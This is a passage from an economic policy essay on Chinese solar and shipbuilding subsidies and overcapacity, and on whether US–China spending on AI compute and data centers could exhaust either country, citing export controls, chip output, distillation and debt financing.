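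Officials elsewhere soon wanted solar companies of their own. In *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*, Ball quotes Peter Xie, an executive at GCL-Poly, which makes polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells. Xie remembers officials in various cities telling him, "I'll give you loans; I'll give you no taxes".

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) counts the subsidies in solar regulations from a database of Chinese law. Between 2007 and 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities introduced 78 subsidies. Most helped people install panels, 27 supported production and 12 supported innovation, with some doing more than one. The subsidies were tax breaks, cheap loans, cheap land and cash. In 2018, Hefei, which also funded ChangXin, offered a 12% subsidy for new production lines. The count probably understates the help cities gave, because it covers only published rules and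 misses private deals between officials and companies.

The output of Chinese solar companies grew 76% a year from 2004 to 2013, or about 160-fold in nine years. The world price of solar panels fell 91% between 2004 and 2019.

### The first bust

After the financial crisis, and again during the euro crisis, European governments cut the subsidies that had created much of the demand for Chinese panels. Chinese companies kept adding factories anyway, and panel prices fell by about two-thirds in two years, according to Legal Business Online (2013).

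In the United States, Evergreen Solar went bankrupt in August 2011, and Solyndra, which had a $535 million federal loan guarantee, filed for bankruptcy in September. In Germany, Solon filed for insolvency that December. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in April 2012.

American solar manufacturing was small to begin with. Its 14 producers of silicon cells and panels employed 1,856 people in 2011, according to pv magazine's *ITC votes in favor of tariffs*. PV Tech's *US Dept. of Commerce announces long-awaited AD and CVD rulings* (2012) reported the Commerce Department's finding that Chinese companies were dumping solar cells at margins of 18% to 250% and receiving subsidies of about 15%. Despite tariffs, nearly 30 American silicon solar plants closed over the next few years while imports grew almost fivefold, according to a trade commission report described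 in Evertiq's *Despite growing domestic demand, nearly 30 U.S. solar factories shutter*.

Chinese companies failed too. Suntech, once the world's biggest maker of solar panels, had borrowed heavily to expand. In March 2013 it defaulted on $541 million of bonds, and eight Chinese banks asked a court to declare its main subsidiary bankrupt. The banks had lent the subsidiary about 7.1 billion yuan ($1.1 billion), according to Weil's *Suntech Power*. Besides overbuilding, the company had put $690 million into apparently fraudulent German bonds, as Physics Today's *Chinese solar industry continues to suffer* (2013) noted. But even Beijing Review (2013), a state magazine, mainly blamed oversupply and government-assisted loans.

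Greentech Media's *Suntech Solar Update* reported that Suntech's home city, Wuxi, planned to pay to keep the local factory and its 10,000 employees working. LDK, another giant, collapsed the same year, and hundreds of smaller Chinese companies stopped operating, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. The central government then rescued the survivors by setting high targets for installing panels in China.

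### The second bust and the campaign against involution

In 2020 China promised to cut its carbon emissions, and local governments again competed for solar factories by offering land, tax breaks and loans. By 2024 the world could make more than twice as many panels as it installed. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024.

Tongwei, the world's largest producer of polysilicon and solar cells, lost 7 billion yuan in 2024 and as much as 10 billion in 2025. Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2026) estimates that China's leading manufacturers together lost more than 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in 2025. CSIS reports that the five largest companies cut their workforces by more than 30% in 2024, and that over 40 smaller ones went bankrupt, were sold or left the industry. Outside China, Norwegian Crystals went bankrupt in 2023, and the Swiss company Meyer Burger closed its main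 German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", a word for struggling harder and harder without getting anywhere. CSIS suggests that they prefer it to "overcapacity" because it is less politically charged. Since 2025 they have tried several ways to stop it:

- Producers set up a company with 3 billion yuan in December 2025 to buy and close inefficient polysilicon plants. Tongwei's loss that year may have been three times as large.
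- The industry ministry ordered energy inspections at 41 polysilicon companies.
- Eight polysilicon makers promised in August 2026 not to sell below a standard measure of cost, as Zhang (2026), in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, reported.
- Regulators tightened energy limits and issued common accounting rules, so that they could prove when a company was selling below cost. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) sees this as a shift in official priorities away from adding capacity.

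The results so far are modest. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026) calculates from company accounts that 22 core solar manufacturers together lost 31.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Several large companies lost less in the third quarter than in the second. But Longi, one of the biggest, had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts had risen from 57% of its assets to 67%. China also installed 54% less solar capacity in those nine months than a year earlier, which made recovery harder.

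Stocks of unsold polysilicon grew during the campaign, from about 522,000 tons at the end of July to 587,000 at the end of October. Producers then cut output, and the industry association expected them to make 84,000 tons in November against demand of 90,000, which would shrink stocks by about 1%.

Polysilicon makers are in a contest of attrition, mostly among Chinese companies, and some have enough cash to wait for others to fail. *硅料首份三季报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that one maker, Daqo, produced 72.5% more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, although it lost 2 billion yuan. It had 11.2 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar assets, enough to cover more than four years of losses at that rate.

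### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

In 2006 Beijing named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and Chinese shipyards received cheap land and steel, low-interest loans and help with financing for their customers. China does not publish the amounts, so *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates them from data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards from 1998 to 2014.

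They built a model in which each yard decides how many ships to build, how much to invest and whether to close, while new companies decide whether to enter. They inferred the costs of building, investing and entering from what companies actually did, and counted the drop in Chinese costs after the policy began as a subsidy. The drop could have had other causes, though their estimates changed little when they allowed for a general trend over time. Finally, they simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

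China spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on shipbuilding subsidies from 2006 to 2013, equal to almost half of its shipyards' total revenue. China's share of the world market was 42%, compared with 29% in a simulation without subsidies. South Korea's share was 39% instead of 48%, and Japan's 20% instead of 23%. About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that other countries would have built.

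An earlier study by Kalouptsidi, which covered only one class of cargo ship, found an even larger effect. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarizes its finding that without subsidies, the Chinese industry would have been half as large and Japan would have gained the most.

Foreign shipyards lost 144 billion yuan in profit because of the subsidies, so China spent more than four yuan for every yuan it cost them. The ratio is still above three to one after the extra 153 billion yuan that Chinese yards made on their ships is subtracted from China's spending. Few rivals quit the industry, and the Japanese and South Korean yards that closed had built only 1.6% of the world's ships.

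Much of the money attracted companies that were bad at building ships. From 2006 to 2013, 143 new Chinese yards opened, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. New yards were more likely than older ones to stand idle. Subsidies also kept some weak yards open. Thirty-eight yards closed, compared with 43 in the simulation. When demand collapsed after 2008, the industry had far more capacity than it could use, and by 2020 almost half of the Chinese yards active at the peak in 2009 were gone.

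Barwick and colleagues measure the return as the extra long-run profit that Chinese shipyards earn for each yuan of subsidy. This profit is net of all the yards' costs, so a return below one yuan means the shipyards gained less than the government spent.

| Type of subsidy | Amount, 2006–13 (billion yuan) | Long-run profit per yuan if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, such as cheap land for new yards | 431 | 0.32 |
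| Production, such as cheap steel | 156 | 0.50 |
| Investment, such as cheap long-term loans | 37 | 0.74 |
| All three together | 624 | 0.18 |

China spent the most on entry subsidies for shipyards, which worked worst because they brought in small, high-cost yards. Production and investment subsidies mainly went to efficient yards. Combining all three did worse than any one alone, because the production and investment money then kept the weak new yards in business.

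China also paid out 90% of the money at the wrong time, during the boom of 2006–08, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. In the simulations, production and investment subsidies return 0.38 yuan per yuan spent in a boom and 0.70 in a slump, when workers and docks are idle. In 2013 the government began choosing which yards to support, and its list favored state-owned companies. The economists could study 56 of the listed yards, and only 31 of these were among the 56 most profitable. Supporting the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 0.71 yuan per yuan.

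### Why cities overbuild

Competition between local governments helps explain the waste in both industries. Suppose a new factory is worth $300 million a year to the city that gets it, but lowers prices enough to cost each of 20 cities, including that one, $20 million a year. The city with the factory gains $280 million, while the country as a whole loses $100 million. Every mayor has a reason to build, and a city that doesn't build still loses $20 million a year for each factory built elsewhere.

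Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a key industry in their plans for 2006–10, and 16 did in their plans for the next five years. Jiangsu set up banks to lend to its shipyards. In solar, Nahm finds that the central government spent much of its time dealing with problems that local governments had created. Local officials also have little reason to let a local company fail, as Wuxi's plan for Suntech suggests, so prices stay low for longer and healthier companies lose money too. Cities that subsidize data centers are also tempted to keep failing companies in business.

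As with memory chips, prices could collapse without anyone wanting to ruin a foreign competitor. Barwick and colleagues considered whether China was trying to force foreign yards out of business and then keep their customers, but so few foreign yards closed that this could explain only a small part of China's gains.

### The case for the subsidies

China's solar subsidies look much better when judged by more than profit. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared cities that introduced solar subsidies with similar cities that did not. Patenting rose 64% in the subsidized cities, and production and exports also grew. They used a national model to check that these cities weren't simply taking business from others. They estimate that local subsidies caused about half of the fall in solar prices, and that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, mainly through cheaper energy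 and higher exports. Environmental benefits roughly double that figure.

Their data end in 2020, so the estimate leaves out the heavy losses since then. It also leaves out what Chinese buyers gained from the even cheaper panels that caused many of those losses. They think China could have had the same benefits for much less money by spending more on innovation and less on production and installation.

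The shipbuilding subsidies look like a poor investment even when buyers' gains are included. Adding the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return only from 18% to 24%, because Chinese yards export more than 80% of their ships. Solar companies learned from one another as they grew, but Barwick and colleagues found no sign that Chinese yards' costs fell as they gained experience building ordinary cargo ships, which shipyards had known how to make for decades. In a 2026 article, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason why the solar policy worked better.

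China may have gained from its shipbuilding subsidies in other ways. A larger world fleet lowered the cost of shipping, and Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that this raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. They did not estimate China's net gain from that trade, but a gain of about eight cents on each extra dollar would have covered the subsidies, and that seems possible. Deliveries of naval ships also grew severalfold, and the 13 yards that build them make commercial ships too. A government preparing for war might accept a poor financial return in exchange for more naval ships.

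China has a stronger position in solar than in shipbuilding. In 2024 it made 93% of the world's polysilicon, 97% of the wafers (the thin slices that become cells) and 86% of the finished panels. CSIS expects the current losses to leave China's leading companies stronger, as the bust of 2012–13 did. But Chinese producers have struggled to turn this position into profit. If they raise prices, competitors can return, and foreign governments can keep Chinese panels out. Behind high trade barriers, American capacity to make panels grew from 14.5 gigawatts a year in 2023 to more than 50 in early 2025. The United States now depends less on foreign suppliers, but its panel factories still import most of their cells and wafers.

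### Exhausting companies and exhausting states

Suntech ran out of money once its lenders stopped funding it. A government can replace the lenders, and for China the cost was small. If Beijing had covered the whole 50 billion yuan that leading solar manufacturers lost in 2025, it would have spent less than 0.04% of Chinese output. Shipbuilding subsidies were larger, at roughly 1% of output in 2006–08. Both figures are far below the share of output that the Soviet Union spent on defense.

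A government can still decide that it has better uses for the money. Beijing is now trying to shrink its solar industry, although it could easily afford to keep supporting it. Waiting for a state to run out of money is therefore a poor plan in an industry of this size, though a rival might hope that the state's leaders lose interest.

The foreign governments weren't exhausted either. They could let their solar companies fail, which meant losing some jobs and depending on Chinese suppliers, or protect them with tariffs. Their citizens also got cheaper goods at China's expense. Barwick and colleagues estimate that lower ship prices saved the world's shipowners 290 billion yuan, about twice what foreign shipyards lost. Only a small part of those savings went to Chinese owners.

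## Could American spending on compute exhaust China?

Keeping up with American spending on compute would cost China about a hundred times as much each year as its leading solar manufacturers lost in 2025 (about $7 billion). China could probably afford this, but it can't yet make or buy enough advanced chips, so American export controls limit it more than American spending does.

### China's spending plans

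Tencent's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Alibaba's was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60%. At that pace the two companies would spend about $79 billion a year.

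Alibaba is already spending more cash than it takes in. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan. The company raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to be positive in the second half of 2028. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building compute because of changes in government rules on compute around the world.

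On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. Adding the power grid could bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. Discussions were at an early stage, and the details could change.

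*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that officials had already projected in January 2025 that investment would total 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they issued guidelines for national data infrastructure. Trivium called the sum "peanuts" because it comes to roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone.

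Officials have since given larger figures. In July the state planning agency said computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry announced 3.8 trillion yuan for "information infrastructure" by 2030, according to EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026).

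These figures probably overlap. Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the planning agency's 4 trillion seems to include them, which may explain most of the difference. The ministry's figure comes from a plan for the whole information and communication sector, so adding it to the others would count many data centers twice. Even 4 trillion yuan is about $118 billion a year, less than a sixth of the American figure.

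The official target for capacity is also modest. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177% in a year. The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which requires growth of about 40% a year. If capacity kept growing at 177% a year, China would reach the target around the end of 2027.

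### Idle data centers and plentiful power

Some of the computing capacity China has already built is idle. Local governments raced to build data centers to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could power them, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The new five-year plan tries to stop this kind of overbuilding, which local officials also encouraged in solar panels. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, thinks export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. In the same publication, Schaefer describes a national network that would pool compute and send work to underused centers.

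Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. Its computing centers used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity, and officials expect them to use about 800 billion, or 6%, by 2030. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026, in the state-run Global Times) contrasts this with a forecast that American data centers will use almost 12% of their country's electricity by then. China's largest grid company plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan by 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years (IEA, *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*, 2026).

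In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group estimate that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, more than twice as much as the United States, partly because most of its new coal plants run less than half the time. But Huawei's flagship AI system uses 2.5 times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same computing. At that ratio, 280 gigawatts of data centers with Chinese chips would do about as much computing as 110 gigawatts with Nvidia chips.

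Building is also cheaper in China. Bloomberg attributes this to lower labor, component and construction costs and to incentives from local governments.

### The case for widening the gap

Americans who want a bigger lead over China base their case mainly on chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and the paper tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. If both figures are right, American companies were spending four times as much and getting about 6.4 times as much new compute.

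The group thinks China's many engineers would not make up for this, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold.

The forecasters still expect an American lead of only three to six months through 2028. American compute is spread among many companies, while in their scenario China puts two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, into a single project. The leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world's compute, so although the United States has five times as much as China, that company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project, an advantage that stricter controls would widen.

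Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wants America and its allies to extend their AI lead over China. Its *2028* (2026) argues that the Chinese government would use the most advanced AI for repression, hacking and military advantage. It cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another in which America has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightens its controls. Anthropic thinks that America and its allies might then lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also give them more influence over AI safety in China. It describes the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

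Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of refusing to consider contrary evidence. But Chinese developers agree that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trails the United States mainly in compute, and that its shortfalls in talent, models and applications all follow from that.

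The forecasters and Anthropic both want to keep chips out of China's hands, which is a different aim from making China spend until it can't go on. But export controls resemble Andrew Marshall's idea of cost imposition, because they cost Washington little and make the rival pay more. The AI Futures Project cites a proposal to improve enforcement for $57 million. If Chinese companies spent $100 billion on compute at prices 60% above normal, $37.5 billion of that would be extra cost. American chipmakers would also lose sales in China, so the total cost to the United States is higher than the enforcement budget.

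Soviet spending on air-defense radars and interceptors did nothing for the Soviet economy, but some of the extra money that Chinese companies pay for compute goes to Chinese chipmakers, which can use it to improve their products. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the export controls to "speed up" the domestic chip industry. Anthropic, however, sees little evidence that Chinese chips will threaten the American lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but that strict enforcement, including on chipmaking equipment, could delay this until the late 2030s.

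### What it would cost to keep up

China's annual economic output is about 140 trillion yuan, or $21 trillion. The table shows what matching $760 billion of American spending would cost China at three price levels.

| Price of compute in China | Annual cost of matching | Share of Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in America | $760 billion | 3.6% |
| 60% higher | $1,216 billion | 5.8% |
| Four times as high | $3,040 billion | 14.5% |

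The Soviet defense burden in 1980 was probably between 13% and 17%. China's burden would be less than half as heavy, even at the prices the AI Futures Project estimates. For China's burden to reach 15% with prices 60% above normal, American companies would have to spend almost $2 trillion a year. That spending, about 6% of American output, would strain the United States as well.

The 5.8% figure is probably too high for the present level of American spending. It applies the 60% premium to everything, although land, labor and construction are cheaper in China, and some of the $760 billion pays for things other than AI. China is also likely to spend about 0.6% of its output on computing networks anyway, if the planning agency's forecast is right. Less efficient chips would add only about $53 billion a year to the electricity bill, or 0.25% of output. This assumes that China would need 75 extra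 gigawatts to do the work of 50 gigawatts of Nvidia data centers, and would pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest price in Rhodium's estimate of supply.

Data centers also earn money, unlike most weapons. Wu expects Alibaba's investments in AI compute to pay for themselves within three years. That is an optimistic forecast from someone who needs investors' support, but if companies recover even half of what they spend, the burden on the country is much lighter than the figures in the table.

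Nobody knows how far prices would rise if China suddenly tried to buy several times as many chips. China would also struggle to find the extra 3% to 5% of output needed to match American spending when, as Bloomberg notes, government debt is already squeezing other spending. It had trouble spending its shipbuilding subsidies well, and those peaked at about 1% of output. Matching American spending would therefore hurt China, but the Soviet Union carried a much heavier burden for decades.

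American spending on compute could exhaust China only if China tried to match it, and China isn't trying to, at least for now. American companies spent five times as much on data centers as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues.

### Money can't buy the chips

The gap is growing partly because Chinese companies can't get the chips they would need to close it. The Taiwanese company TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for the most advanced processors as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for their best ones. The United States and its allies restrict SMIC's access to the equipment it would need to catch up.

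Goujon and colleagues estimate how many of Huawei's Ascend AI chips China could make in 2027. If a quarter of its advanced chipmaking capacity goes to these chips and many of them are defective, it could make about 1.2 million. If half of the capacity goes to them and half of the chips work, it could make more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips, which are more powerful, in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its output is growing fast.

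Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of it, and America's Micron makes the rest. American rules prohibit selling this memory to China. China's ChangXin aims to mass-produce an older type in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can. Until it does, Huawei could have plenty of processors but too little memory to turn them into finished AI chips.

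If Beijing doubled its budget for compute in 2027, much of the extra money would go to higher prices for the same chips. More money would help later, by paying for factories and equipment. Chinese chipmakers still buy about three-quarters of their equipment from foreign companies, but the five largest Chinese suppliers have been growing at about 36% a year, while their five biggest foreign competitors' sales in China have slipped. China also has a $47.5 billion national chip fund.

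Beijing may be willing to go short of compute for a while to help its own chip industry. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are about a generation old, to China, but by June 2026 no shipments had begun. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Beijing was increasingly confident it could replace some foreign chips with Chinese ones.

### Cheaper answers

A developer short of chips can try to get more out of each one. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% more computation. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only an estimated 50 billion to 100 billion of them at a time. Liang says the largest American models use 800 billion, and that Chinese developers are "far from being able to train" one that size. Anthropic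 says researchers need a lot of compute to discover more efficient methods, so the richer side should find more of them.

Many Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download and run. These users supply their own compute, so the developer doesn't have to pay to serve them. In 2025 Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models for 31%. Some businesses now give routine work to cheap Chinese models and save their most complex work for American ones, cutting the cost of running AI by as much as 90%. This takes revenue from the companies paying for American data centers. But open models earn their developers little, and some Chinese companies have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate a license.

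Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips abroad. Export rules covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese developer could legally train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally import. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. By renting, Chinese companies also get access to better chips without having to build the data centers themselves.

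In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Ganglani reports that companies must now get a license to ship advanced chips to data centers in Brazil or any of four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, and that large data centers need one to rent a lot of compute to Chinese customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must also identify their end users. Tencent said the rule would have little effect on its cloud business, because it mostly runs finished models and can do that on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Lau said that training Tencent's next model would take longer, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

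In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to get such answers from scratch. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, and it wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal. Distillation still takes a good deal of compute, and it works best for catching up because it requires a stronger model to copy.

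Distillation makes outspending China harder. When American companies spend billions on a better model, Chinese developers can train their own models on its answers, so some of the American money helps China. The Cold War had no close parallel, since an American missile shield would have been no use to the Soviet engineers working on ways to get past it.

A country can also focus less on having the best model and more on using good ones widely. China's "AI+" plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although it is unclear how this would be measured. China had more than two million factory robots in 2024, five times as many as the United States. Survey results differ on which country uses AI more. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites one survey in which 83% of Chinese organizations and 65% of American ones used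 generative AI, and another in which 15% of working-age Chinese and 26% of working-age Americans used AI.

Widespread use of AI also takes a lot of compute. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), AI models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years before. AI agents that work on long tasks need far more compute than chatbots do. China can serve many people with small models and domestic chips, but this cannot fully make up for its chip shortage.

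Together these methods have kept China close. Since 2023 its best models have trailed American ones by three to 14 months on an index that combines more than 50 tests, even though the spending gap doubled. Some of the compute American companies paid for in 2025 may not have improved their models yet, so their lead could still widen. Goujon and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell how much China's progress depends on American chips and models. If it depends on them heavily, Washington could slow China considerably by policing rented chips and distillation. It can do much less about efficient training methods or models that people have already downloaded.

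China could also retaliate. Congress is considering a bill to make allied countries stop servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories, and Goujon and colleagues think Beijing might respond by restricting exports of tungsten, magnets and other materials that equipment makers need. The lost sales would cost China far less than building as many data centers as the United States.

### How people in China describe the contest

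Chinese executives' complaints about American policy are mostly about chips. Liang and Lau both say a lack of compute slows them down, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge". The executives have some reason to emphasize the shortage, since it helps explain to investors why their models are behind, but their account is consistent with the production figures.

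State media are more confident. Li compares each country to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and says America's shortest stave is electricity. On this view, American companies may not have enough power to make full use of their chips. Anthropic suspects that when Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile, they are trying to influence American policy.

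The planning agency presents the investment as good for the economy. Computing is one of six networks, along with water pipes and power lines, that Beijing wants to build to increase demand and stabilize growth. A government looking for things to build will not see every yuan spent on data centers as a loss, although it can still waste money on ones nobody uses.

None of these people compares China's position with the Soviet Union's or describes American data centers as an attempt to bankrupt China. Gorbachev, by contrast, told the Politburo that the Americans hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy through an arms race. Chinese leaders may say something similar in private, as he did, but in public they complain that Washington is withholding chips.

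Chinese developers show little sign of discouragement either. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told employees that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Even Wu, who may cut Alibaba's plans for building compute, said the company's own chips could already train very large models. Alibaba plans to release its next AI chip in early 2027.

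## Could the data-center boom exhaust the United States?

American companies are spending several times as much on compute as Chinese ones, so they could run short of money first. Investors have begun to worry. On October 29, 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value, or about $500 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) calls it the company's worst trading day ever. Alphabet had missed revenue and earnings forecasts in a quarter when its capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion.

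### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion from July through September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this spending is on AI compute, since about a third of Amazon's spending last quarter was outside its cloud division.

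*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts the whole American build-out at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the country's output. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will average 3.6% of output from 2025 through 2032. The same paper estimates that railroads took about 2.2% of American output a year from 1870 to 1890, and that the internet and fiber-optic boom took about 1.1%.

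The United States carried a heavier defense burden in the 1980s, so it can bear the data-center boom, but the boom does have economic costs. Furman finds that private investment in everything except data centers and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell 22% in a year. High interest rates probably explain part of these declines, and the boom helps keep rates high.

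### Where the money comes from

Until recently these companies paid for their data centers out of profits. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the four companies and Oracle to make more than $800 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, which for the first time would exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, at $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion the year before. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

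Companies have borrowed to fill the gap. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reports a separate Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion in AI-related borrowing for 2026. In about a week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise another $131 billion, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon (ServerNews, *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*, 2026).

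The big companies can carry this much debt for now. Since the end of 2024 their debts have grown by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). That is only a little over one dollar of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings. But this measure doesn't subtract depreciation, which is one of the largest costs of owning AI chips. The same article forecasts that the companies' free cash flow will bottom out at minus $200 billion in 2027 and then recover as capital expenditure slows.

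Much of what the companies owe does not count as debt. Five of them have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centers and related things over the coming years, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. In a war of attrition, such promises help convince rivals that a company will stay, but the company still has to pay if customers don't appear.

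Van Nieuwerburgh uses Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana to show how a company can keep such obligations off its books. Meta sold 80% of the project to an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against about $30 billion of assets. Meta rents the building on a series of four-year leases. If it leaves early, it must make up some of the building's lost value, but accounting rules let it leave both the rent and this guarantee off its books for now. The owners have invested only about $3 billion in the project, so a 10% fall in its value would erase their stake, and any further fall would hurt the lenders.

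Some of the money also comes from chip sellers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites estimates of more than $800 billion in circular deals. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI spends it on renting computers from Oracle, and Oracle spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then report $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer had paid anything. The $800 billion includes both signed contracts and much looser promises. A plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was only a letter of intent, and it stalled in February 2026.

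### How much of it is public money

The federal government and the states support the boom in several ways:

- A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year. On $100 billion of servers, at a 21% tax rate, that saves $21 billion immediately. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $17.5 billion today, assuming that money costs 10% a year. The faster deduction is therefore worth about $3.5 billion.
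- Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus needs $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so an exemption from a 6% tax would save its owner $336 million.
- The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and the 2025 law raised a tax credit for building them from 25% to 35%. The government later turned grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10%.
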